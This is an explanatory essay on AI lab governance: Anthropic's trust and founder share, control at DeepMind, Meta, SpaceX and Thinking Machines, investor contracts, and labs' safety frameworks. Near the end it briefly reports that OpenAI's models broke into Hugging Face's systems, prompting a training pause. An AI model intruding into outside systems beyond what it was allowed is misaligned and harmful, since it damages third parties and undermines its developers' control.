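Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because of the trust's power over the board. That status exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee, which allows Daniela Amodei, a founder who also chairs the board, to sit on the committee. At most companies with the exemption, the controlling holder uses it to keep its own people in charge, but at Anthropic the exemption comes from the trust's control and benefits a founder.

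### The founders' share

Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders with the usual multiple-vote shares lose voting power as they sell stock or the company issues more. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the vote however many shares the company issues. They also each own about 240 million voting Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away most of their equity, but doing so would not reduce the Class F vote.

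The single Class F share belongs to the Founder LLC, whose members are the two Amodeis and their five co-founders: Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. A majority of the continuing founders, currently four of the seven, decides how to vote the share. If no majority agrees, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

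Let *a* be the fraction of Class A votes in favour of a measure, and assume that everybody votes. The total in favour is then

- 50.1% + 49.9% × *a* if the founders support it
- 49.9% × *a* if they oppose it
- *a* if they are deadlocked.

Suppose holders of 70% of the Class A votes oppose a measure, so *a* is 30%. If the founders back the measure, it passes with about 65% of the total vote, made up of their 50.1% and about 15% from Class A. If they are deadlocked, their votes also split 30 to 70, and it fails with 30%. Even a unanimous Class A vote can't change the result when the founders agree with each other. The Class A vote, which includes the founders' own Class A shares, decides the result only when they are deadlocked.

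The deadlock rule gives divided founders a reason to compromise, because a split hands the decision to investors. It also prevents a chief executive who has lost the other founders' support from using the Class F share, which leaves Dario Amodei in a weaker position than a founder who personally holds most of the votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. Those votes could matter in a deadlock but not when the founders are united.

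The Class F share ends once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, the founders who remain keep the full 50.1% vote. If four left, two of the remaining three could decide how to cast it.

Once the share is gone, Class A stockholders will control the general vote, but they won't be able to take over the board quickly. KSL reports that the directors will then be split into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so only some seats will come up for election each year. The trust's share has no expiry date, so even a hostile buyer of every Class A share would face a board on which the trust elects the majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, therefore expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it after that.

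### What employees vote on

According to Anthropic's cover page, Class E stock carries votes only on "certain limited matters", which the page doesn't list. Popular AI describes them as "specified protections". By these descriptions, employees with Class E stock have no general vote and don't use it to elect directors in ordinary elections or to approve models. Any who also own Class A shares can vote those like other stockholders.

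In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan for employees' stock to break ties on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 the following month, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Both accounts would make sense if employees cast the deciding votes when the founders want to change the trust's powers and the trustees refuse. This is an inference from short descriptions, and the Class E provision could be narrower.

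If this account is right, Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used informally in 2023. OpenAI's employees had no vote on Sam Altman's return, so they threatened to leave. Anthropic's employees could use their vote to check both the founders and the trust. They could settle a conflict between the two without anybody resigning, or protect the trust by refusing to side with the founders.

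The value of the employee vote as a check depends on how freely employees cast it. The founders run the company that hires, promotes and dismisses them. In a crisis, staff are likely to hear the executives' side first and in more detail, as they did at OpenAI. But employees know more than most investors about the models and the people in charge of them. Class E stock has no economic value, but many of the employees who vote it own other Anthropic shares whose price could depend on the result.

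### Who can change or end the trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees could ordinarily change the trust by agreeing on a change with either the board or the other stockholders. "Failsafe" provisions also allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic explained that the trust was an experiment and that few people get one right on the first try.

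The announcement did not give the thresholds. A figure of 85% has since circulated, but neither the announcement nor loops's account of the October 2026 certificate gives that figure or an alternative to it.

That certificate had no provision for stockholders to override the trust. It allowed the conversion of Class T stock into ordinary stock, which would have ended the trust's power to elect directors, but only with the consent of both the trust and supermajorities of several classes of stockholders. From this, loops reasoned that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The trust also seemed to be a party to an unpublished voting agreement, which could in principle restrict whom it may appoint. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also described the trust's rules as undisclosed,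 four days before Anthropic filed its S-1.

The most important new information comes from Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, which describes a power that founders and employees hold jointly. His summary doesn't give the threshold for using it, so the 85% figure is unconfirmed, both as the old rule and as the current one.

If ending the trust required 85% of the general vote, the founders would contribute 50.1% and need another 34.9%, which is about 70% of the Class A votes. Either group, founders or investors, could block the other from ending the trust. Under a rule that requires only founders and employees to agree, outside investors would have no part in the decision. That would protect the trust from a takeover by impatient stockholders, but it would let founders and employees end a trust that is meant to oversee their own company.

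Anthropic has also planned for the Class T stock ending up with someone who doesn't share its mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the company's provisions on its public benefit purpose. This is a modest safeguard, because PBC law binds directors loosely and the new holder would choose most of them.

### What the trust is known to have done

The trust has used its main power several times. It appointed Narasimhan to the board in April 2026, and loops's list implies that it also chose Hastings, Kreps and Liddell. It has replaced four of its five original members. Anthropic published statements by departing trustees, including Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who praised the leadership's commitment to safety. No trustee is known to have resigned in protest.

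Kahn reports that trustees also advise executives on major decisions, especially about AI's risks and effects on society. They reportedly advised on the limited release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic did not offer to the general public. Such advice may be the trust's most frequent contribution, but its influence is hard to assess from outside. Anthropic had its own reasons to restrict a model that could help attackers, and might have done the same without the trustees' advice.

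The trust wrote a closing commentary for the company's 2026 Public Benefit Report, in which Anthropic (2026) assesses its progress under five headings, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety. The company intends to publish the report every year, which is more than Delaware law requires. An annual commentary would give the trustees a regular chance to criticise Anthropic in public, but they might not use it in a serious disagreement because it appears in the company's own report.

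The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or made executives reverse a decision. This could be because the trustees and the founders have agreed on everything important, or because the trustees have conceded early in disagreements, and the public record would be the same either way.

### The dispute over the trust's strength

Critics have called the trust powerless, partly because of limits on what the trustees may do. Popular AI points out that Anthropic's S-1 explicitly denies them any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Anthropic's own descriptions indicate that the trust receives advance notice of certain actions, which is a weaker power than the ability to block important decisions that Bilanz reports. Under the October certificate, these actions included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's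 shares. After receiving notice, the trustees can object, and their directors can vote against the plan. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself.

This criticism underrates the power to choose directors. The trust can change the company's leadership through the four directors it elects, without winning any stockholder's vote, which no outside investor in Anthropic can do. Directors who know they can be removed by the trustees also have a reason to listen to the trustees before anything reaches a vote. In 2023 Anthropic expected the trustees to deal with long-range issues, and it never meant them to run the business. One such issue was whether leaders had incentives to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks.

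A better reason to doubt the trust is that the exact conditions for overruling it are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much power it would keep in a conflict with the founders. The empty board seat is another reason for doubt, because ambitious trustees would hardly have left it open for months while the company prepared to go public.

A separate complaint is that the trustees know too little about AI safety. Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics, and none has made a career of AI safety research. The original five included Christiano, a career AI safety researcher. Anthropic's S-1 still lists AI safety first among the trust's intended areas of expertise.

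One reply is that trustees mainly need to judge people and institutions. Bernanke led a central bank through the 2008 financial crisis, when the firms that understood the risks best had strong reasons to play them down. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on technical questions. Both can ask why a test went badly without knowing how to train a language model. Disagreeing with Anthropic's founders may also be easier for trustees from outside the field than for alignment researchers who have worked with the founders for years.

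The reply would be stronger if the trust had chosen directors with the knowledge its trustees lack. By late October the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of whom is an AI safety researcher. Narasimhan has experience of a business that must prove its products safe before selling them, which few technology executives have. Still, the trustees and the directors they elected would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them what a dangerous test result means, which would put them in the position of the uninformed board in Aghion and Tirole's model. The trustees could reduce this dependence by giving a board seat to someone who can interpret the evidence without help.

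### A release the trustees want to stop

If Anthropic planned to release a model that the trustees would consider too dangerous, they might not hear about it beforehand, because a release is not among the known examples of actions that require advance notice. If they did hear, they could advise the executives to wait and take their concerns to the directors they elected, of whom there are four when all the seats are filled.

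Those directors owe their duties to the company and must decide for themselves. If all four agree with the trustees, they can halt the release by four votes to three. The founders can't use their 50.1% to remove these directors, because the general vote doesn't cover the trust's seats. If one of the four sides with the founders, the halt fails by the same margin. The trustees can then remove that director, but they are unlikely to find, vet and elect a replacement by Friday.

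The trust is therefore better suited to changing who runs Anthropic over several months than to stopping a single release. It could replace a director who repeatedly ignored test results, and a board with four such replacements could dismiss the chief executive. If the founders objected, and if Mowshowitz has read the S-1 correctly, they could ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. The outcome would then depend on the votes of employees, who work for the founders but might know better than anyone else in the dispute whether the trustees were right.

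## Parent companies, sole founders and large investors

OpenAI and Anthropic each let a body with a public mission choose most or all of their directors. Several rivals have no such body. Google owns Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026. Large investors and suppliers can also influence labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, through their contracts.

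### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. DeepMind's founders did not want Google alone to decide what happened to any artificial general intelligence (AGI) they built. Before the sale, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. 9to5Google, citing the magazine 1843, reports that the contract prevented Google from taking over DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI. The companies did not say who sat on that board, though all three founders were rumoured to be members.

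DeepMind's agreement with Google would have been hard to enforce, though it sounded strong. Google owned DeepMind and could replace its directors. If Google had broken the agreement, only DeepMind could have sued, unless the founders had also signed in their own names.

DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofits, as Singh (2021) recounts in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were developing. Google replied that nonprofit status made no sense given how much it had invested in DeepMind. In April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review its work instead.

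DeepMind had little bargaining power because Google already owned it and paid for its researchers and computers. The researchers could have threatened to quit, but no other company is known to have been ready to hire them all, as one was for OpenAI's staff in 2023.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined unit. Hassabis gave up that job in August 2026 and became the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, its former chief technology officer, now runs the unit and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai answers to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes between them. Hassabis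 is not known to have any power to overrule Kavukcuoglu or Pichai in his new role, although his title resembles that of a company's board chair.

*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers said power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. They worried that without Hassabis, the old firewall between DeepMind and Google would break down. Google disputes this and says that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. That may well be true, but Google grants that autonomy and can withdraw it. Hassabis had a lot of real authority because Google needed him, and his successor doesn't inherit that authority with the job.

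A parent company's promises also do not always last. DeepMind's founders reportedly sold it on condition that Google keep the lab's technology out of military use. Google has since agreed to let the US military use its models, despite staff campaigns against such work.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, announced that he was leaving with three senior colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation (PBC). He said the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Google will still invest in it and supply its computing.

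### Zuckerberg's and Musk's votes

Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls 60% of its votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). His Class B shares carry ten votes each, and the shares that the public buys carry one. If he held all the ten-vote shares, his 13 of every 100 shares would carry 130 votes and the other 87 would carry 87, giving him 60% of the total. He would then keep a majority until his stake fell to about 9%, so he could sell more than a quarter of his shares and still win every ordinary vote.

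Meta's directors can still fire Zuckerberg as chief executive or order him to stop a release, but he has the votes to replace them with people who will reverse the decision. Their approval matters more in a deal that benefits Zuckerberg personally. In decisions about AI models, they can mainly argue with him, delay him a little and resign in public.

SpaceX's directors have even less power over Musk. In June 2026, just before the company listed its shares, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his voting power after the sale at 82.3% if the banks running it bought all the extra shares they had a right to. SpaceX later announced that they had. Fortune (2026) put his share of the equity at 42% shortly before the listing.

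SpaceX also has one-vote and ten-vote shares, but its ten-vote Class B shares elect a majority of the board by themselves. Musk held 93.6% of the Class B shares before the offering, according to investingLive (2026). Even if his share of the total vote fell below half, he could still choose most of the directors as long as he owned most of the Class B shares.

The other protection is a clause, quoted in *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026), that lets only holders of a majority of the Class B votes remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. If SpaceX's directors ordered Musk to withdraw an xAI model and he refused, they could not dismiss him. They could perhaps go to court, unless he replaced them first.

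Overseers of several investment funds protested in a letter that Musk could be fired only if he voted for it. Stockholders who dislike his decisions will also find it hard to sue. Wang reported in April that SpaceX's filing would force some legal claims into arbitration and restrict where stockholders could bring them. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in 2024, long before the merger.

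In early 2024 Musk said he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla, his car company, before he would build AI there. He described this as enough to be influential, but "not so much that I can’t be overturned", whereas at SpaceX he cannot be overturned.

### Mira Murati's deciding vote

Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, a much smaller company, after leaving OpenAI. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* reported that investors were about to put in $2 billion on terms that would give Murati one more board vote than all the other directors combined. With four other directors, she would have five of the nine votes. Adding directors would not let the others outvote her, because her share of votes would be recalculated to keep her one ahead.

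The investor Nnamdi Okike, quoted in Fortune (2025), said that such a term "invalidates the core function of the board". Okike's example was a decision about when to sell the company, in which the other directors would have no real say. The founding team's shares also reportedly carried 100 times the votes of ordinary shares.

A dispute much like Okike's example came within a year. On January 12, 2026, Murati met Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, three colleagues from the founding team. *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines* describes them as deeply unhappy with the company's direction. The company was behind its rivals in releasing products and was struggling to raise money at a $50 billion valuation. The three had urged Murati to make a deal, and Meta had discussed buying the company.

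Two days later, Murati told the whole staff at a meeting that she had fired Zoph. Metz and Schoenholz quit by Slack message during the meeting, according to The Decoder. OpenAI soon announced that it had hired all three, and at least two more researchers left the next day.

Accounts of Zoph's firing conflict. Murati reportedly cited "unethical conduct", while The Decoder attributes it to poor performance and talking to competitors. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes a memo in which the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics. Neither Murati nor Simo, who had been recruiting Zoph for weeks, was a neutral source.

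Money may have contributed to the departures as much as the argument over direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The researcher also said there had been frustration over the product plans, but that Murati's company had recently resolved it.

If the reports of her board vote are right, the other directors could not have forced Murati to sell the company or keep Zoph, even by voting together. But the people she had outvoted could leave, and they took a good part of the company's value with them. Three of the six co-founders had now left, including one who had gone to Meta the previous autumn. The company survived under Murati's control, and by September it was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from the chipmaker Nvidia, as Dina (2026)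 reported in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*.

In June, Murati argued publicly that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). She holds extra votes, and giving them up would add one such check.

### SoftBank's deadline

Investors without a controlling vote can still make their funding depend on a company's decisions. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but announced that the total could drop to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of the year. Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 round could reportedly ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years.

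OpenAI's board could still reject the restructuring under SoftBank's condition, but doing so would have meant giving up as much as $20 billion. The deadline probably also strengthened the bargaining position of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They had no investment at risk, while OpenAI would lose half the money if negotiations ran past the deadline. OpenAI accepted their terms and closed the deal two months early.

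OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control but removed the profit caps, and SoftBank still invested the full amount. SoftBank evidently wanted ordinary shares in OpenAI much more than it wanted an end to the nonprofit's control.

### Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

In October 2025, Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $135 billion. That stake fell to about 23% in the March 2026 funding round if Microsoft bought nothing and all the money went into new shares. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI has mattered more than its shares, which do not let it appoint a director. It gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024.

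For years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. The nonprofit's directors could therefore cut off their largest investor from their best technology by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. They also had a strong financial interest in that decision, which gave Microsoft good reason to want someone else to check it.

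The two companies have since changed the contract twice. OpenAI (2025) announced the first change on the day it completed its restructuring, and Microsoft (2026) announced the second on April 27.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who determines AGI | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
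| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a total cap |
| Sales through other cloud companies | Allowed for some products | Allowed for all products |

In February 2026, the companies were still saying that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed (Willison, 2026). Directions on Microsoft (2026) reads the April terms as ending the link between AGI and the payments. That seems right, although the full contract is not public and the panel might still serve another purpose. Under the October version, for instance, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The April announcement does not mention this access.

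Under the published terms, neither Microsoft's licence nor its payments depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI, so nobody has to determine whether it has. This removes a likely source of lawsuits and a financial motive for calling a model AGI too early or too late. It also removes the nonprofit's former power to keep the most advanced systems from a large company.

Microsoft's rights may complicate the work of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee too. Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights to research covered models meant only for internal use. The terms provided for "appropriate safety guardrails" on models built after AGI but did not define them. It is unclear whether Microsoft could still use a model if the committee halted its release.

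OpenAI has become less dependent on Microsoft. Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to buy a large amount of capacity on Amazon's chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not go to court, and it gave up its exclusive rights within months.

### Investors who are also suppliers

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It describes three kinds of rights that the investors held to varying degrees. Consultation rights require a lab to inform its partner of certain decisions or discuss them beforehand. Control rights can go further, for example by requiring the partner's consent. Exclusivity rights limit which other companies the lab may work with.

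FTC staff also found that the labs had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. Some investors could see confidential technical and business information. The staff worried that labs would find it expensive to switch suppliers, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Some of the terms, notably Microsoft's, have since changed.

Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic but have no general voting rights. Britain's competition authority concluded in November 2024 that Google's partnership had not given it material influence over Anthropic. Google's lack of voting rights supports that conclusion, but Anthropic needs Amazon's and Google's computers to train and run its models. A supplier can refuse to add capacity or ask for a higher price when a contract ends. Google also competes with Anthropic, so it has a reason to serve its own models first when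 chips are scarce.

Neither Amazon nor Google can put much pressure on Anthropic, though. Harming Anthropic would reduce the value of their own shares in it, and they would lose a huge customer if it went elsewhere. Anthropic has also found other suppliers, including SpaceX. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that SpaceX has a contract to supply Anthropic with computing for $1.25 billion a month. This makes Anthropic less dependent on Amazon and Google, but somewhat dependent on Musk, who owns a rival lab and controls SpaceX almost completely.

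The size of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bills may restrict its directors more than any one supplier does. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Most of those payments will presumably fall due whether or not Anthropic releases its next model on time. A board that wanted a six-month pause would have to find the money elsewhere, even if no supplier threatened it.

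### Is it better to have one person in charge?

A founder with a majority of the votes can decide quickly and stick to the decision even if the share price falls. Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a nervous board might have debated that for months. If Zuckerberg became convinced that a model was dangerous, he could cancel it the same day, and no investor could remove him for it. Directors who fear losing their seats would find it harder to cancel a model.

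Some evidence suggests that investors do well under founders like this. Lichtenberg also reports Jay Ritter's figures on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. Over their first three years, those with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But the founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the returns. Stockholder returns are also a poor measure of how a company treats risks to everyone else.

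The main objection to concentrated control is that nobody inside the company can overrule a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that a founder wrongly approves 10% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. If each release also needed the consent of a second person, who was just as fallible but made unrelated mistakes, only 1% of dangerous models would get through (0.1 × 0.1), but the two would block 19% of safe ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

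For most products that would be a bad trade, because a needless delay costs money and a company can usually fix a bad product after launch. But blocking nearly twice as many safe models may be justified if a dangerous model could cause a disaster, or if the company is about to publish weights that it can never recall. The benefit also depends on the two people making different mistakes. A director whom the founder chose, and who hears about the model mainly from the founder's staff, will tend to be wrong when the founder is.

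Defenders of founder control also argue that it makes clear whom the public should hold responsible. This is true, and an advantage over OpenAI, where executives, two overlapping boards and a committee could each blame another for a bad release. But somebody must be able to hold that person to account. At SpaceX, neither the directors nor the outside stockholders can remove Musk, and the stockholders have limited access to the courts. That leaves regulators, customers and employees, most of whom will find out about a bad decision only after he has made it.

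The case for one person in charge is therefore good for hiring, spending and most products, but weak for the few decisions that nobody can undo. A founder could give an independent committee a veto over those decisions that the founder could not revoke, and keep control of everything else. Neither Zuckerberg nor Musk is known to have done this.

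## Who decides to train, release or pause a model

Company law does not specify who must approve a new AI model. Labs set this out in their safety frameworks, published rules on what they must test and do before training or releasing more capable models. Under these rules, the chief executive decides at OpenAI and Anthropic, alone or with one colleague. Directors are told of the decision and can intervene.

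### A new model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical, meaning it could create a severe threat with no precedent, also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

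Starting a training run is usually an ordinary management decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies mainly before a release. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of company leaders from different departments. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper testing, for instance by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards. The SAG then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or changing the plan.

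At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. That person can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so the group cannot block a decision by delaying its advice. The same person appoints the SAG's members to one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A member who keeps recommending delays may not be reappointed.

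OpenAI did not identify the members when it published these rules. Sandhini Agarwal led the group at the time, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, but has since left the company.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The framework does not require the committee to approve each release in advance, although its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it does a final review of models.

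### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of making its safety framework work. Under the May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff tested a model and reported to the chief executive and this officer, who decided together whether to go ahead. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before proceeding. The officer also interpreted the policy, received anonymous reports of violations and told the board about serious ones. The 2026 version, in force since July, keeps what the company describes as similar governance commitments.

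Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group, because the officer's approval is part of the decision. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. A founder is harder for a chief executive to ignore than an ordinary employee, but Kaplan also owns a large stake in the company whose products he may have to delay.

The 2026 policy also introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains whether it thinks the benefits of training and releasing its models justify the dangers. Since April the trust has been able to request an outside review of these reports. Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, and the trust must receive regular briefings, according to Anthropic's (2026) list of changes.

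### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind relies on internal committees. Under the 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff test whether a model is approaching a "critical capability level". If it reaches one, they write a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The model can go on general release only after the appropriate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version named three councils that could be involved, two at DeepMind and one at Google. No published rule is known to give an outsider a vote.

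| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Its staff, sometimes with outsiders | Its staff, sometimes with outsiders | Its staff, sometimes with outsiders |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils and executives |
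| Who is told | The SSC | The board and the LTBT | The councils, and governments in some severe cases |
| Who can overrule | The SSC or the board | The board | Google's chief executive or Alphabet's board |
| Who changes the rules | Chief executive or a delegate, after the SAG's advice | The board, after consulting the LTBT | Google |

### How executives keep their discretion

Executives often have to use their judgment to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. For example, a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and automation is a plausible cause.

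Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, the gain is ninefold, and a doubled year would bring an 81-fold (9 × 9) gain. No single test can measure such a doubling. In a securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed.

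Executives can also help change the rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, promised to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. Four more versions had followed by July.

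OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical capability level, but it had not done so by September 2026. A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already pointed out that the company had yet to specify how it would respond to such models.

A separate clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

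Finally, executives control much of what directors learn, because the people who test the models work for the executives. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for each risk reported to its head of safety. Either way, the test results pass through management before they reach a director.

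### The framework that California can enforce

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it has designated as its safety framework under California's SB 53. That law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. California can therefore penalise OpenAI under SB 53 for breaking the new framework, but probably not for breaking the Preparedness Framework, which remains voluntary.

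| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary | OpenAI's framework under SB 53 |
| Models covered | Released models and some used only inside OpenAI | Mostly released models |
| Models at the highest level of capability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit rule to halt development |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
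| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it considers it warranted and feasible | OpenAI may ask for outside input |

Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the old one. That is fair for the decisions that matter most here, since the new framework drops the duty to halt development. But it covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate categories of risk, and it counts much smaller disasters as severe. OpenAI must also publish and justify material changes to the framework within 30 days and present them to the SSC.

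The new framework bars OpenAI from releasing a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But OpenAI defines those levels and decides whether the model meets them, so the state could more easily prove that the company skipped a required report than that it misjudged a danger.

Anthropic makes a similar division. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and the company uses separate documents for what the law requires.

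### The promise of 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Leike resigned that month, writing that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Sutskever left too, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

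OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only 20% of the computing power the company had in 2023. If the total had then tripled, the promised amount would have been less than 7% of it. OpenAI also published no schedule, so outsiders could not tell whether it was behind in any given month. Boards rarely vote on how to divide chips among teams, and if OpenAI broke the promise, the researchers could only complain or leave.

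### OpenAI pauses training and restarts it

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. By July 30, Sam Altman had said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

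This was OpenAI's first pause in AI development over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI reported that the pause delayed its research and estimated that its expanded monitoring needed extra computing equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used.

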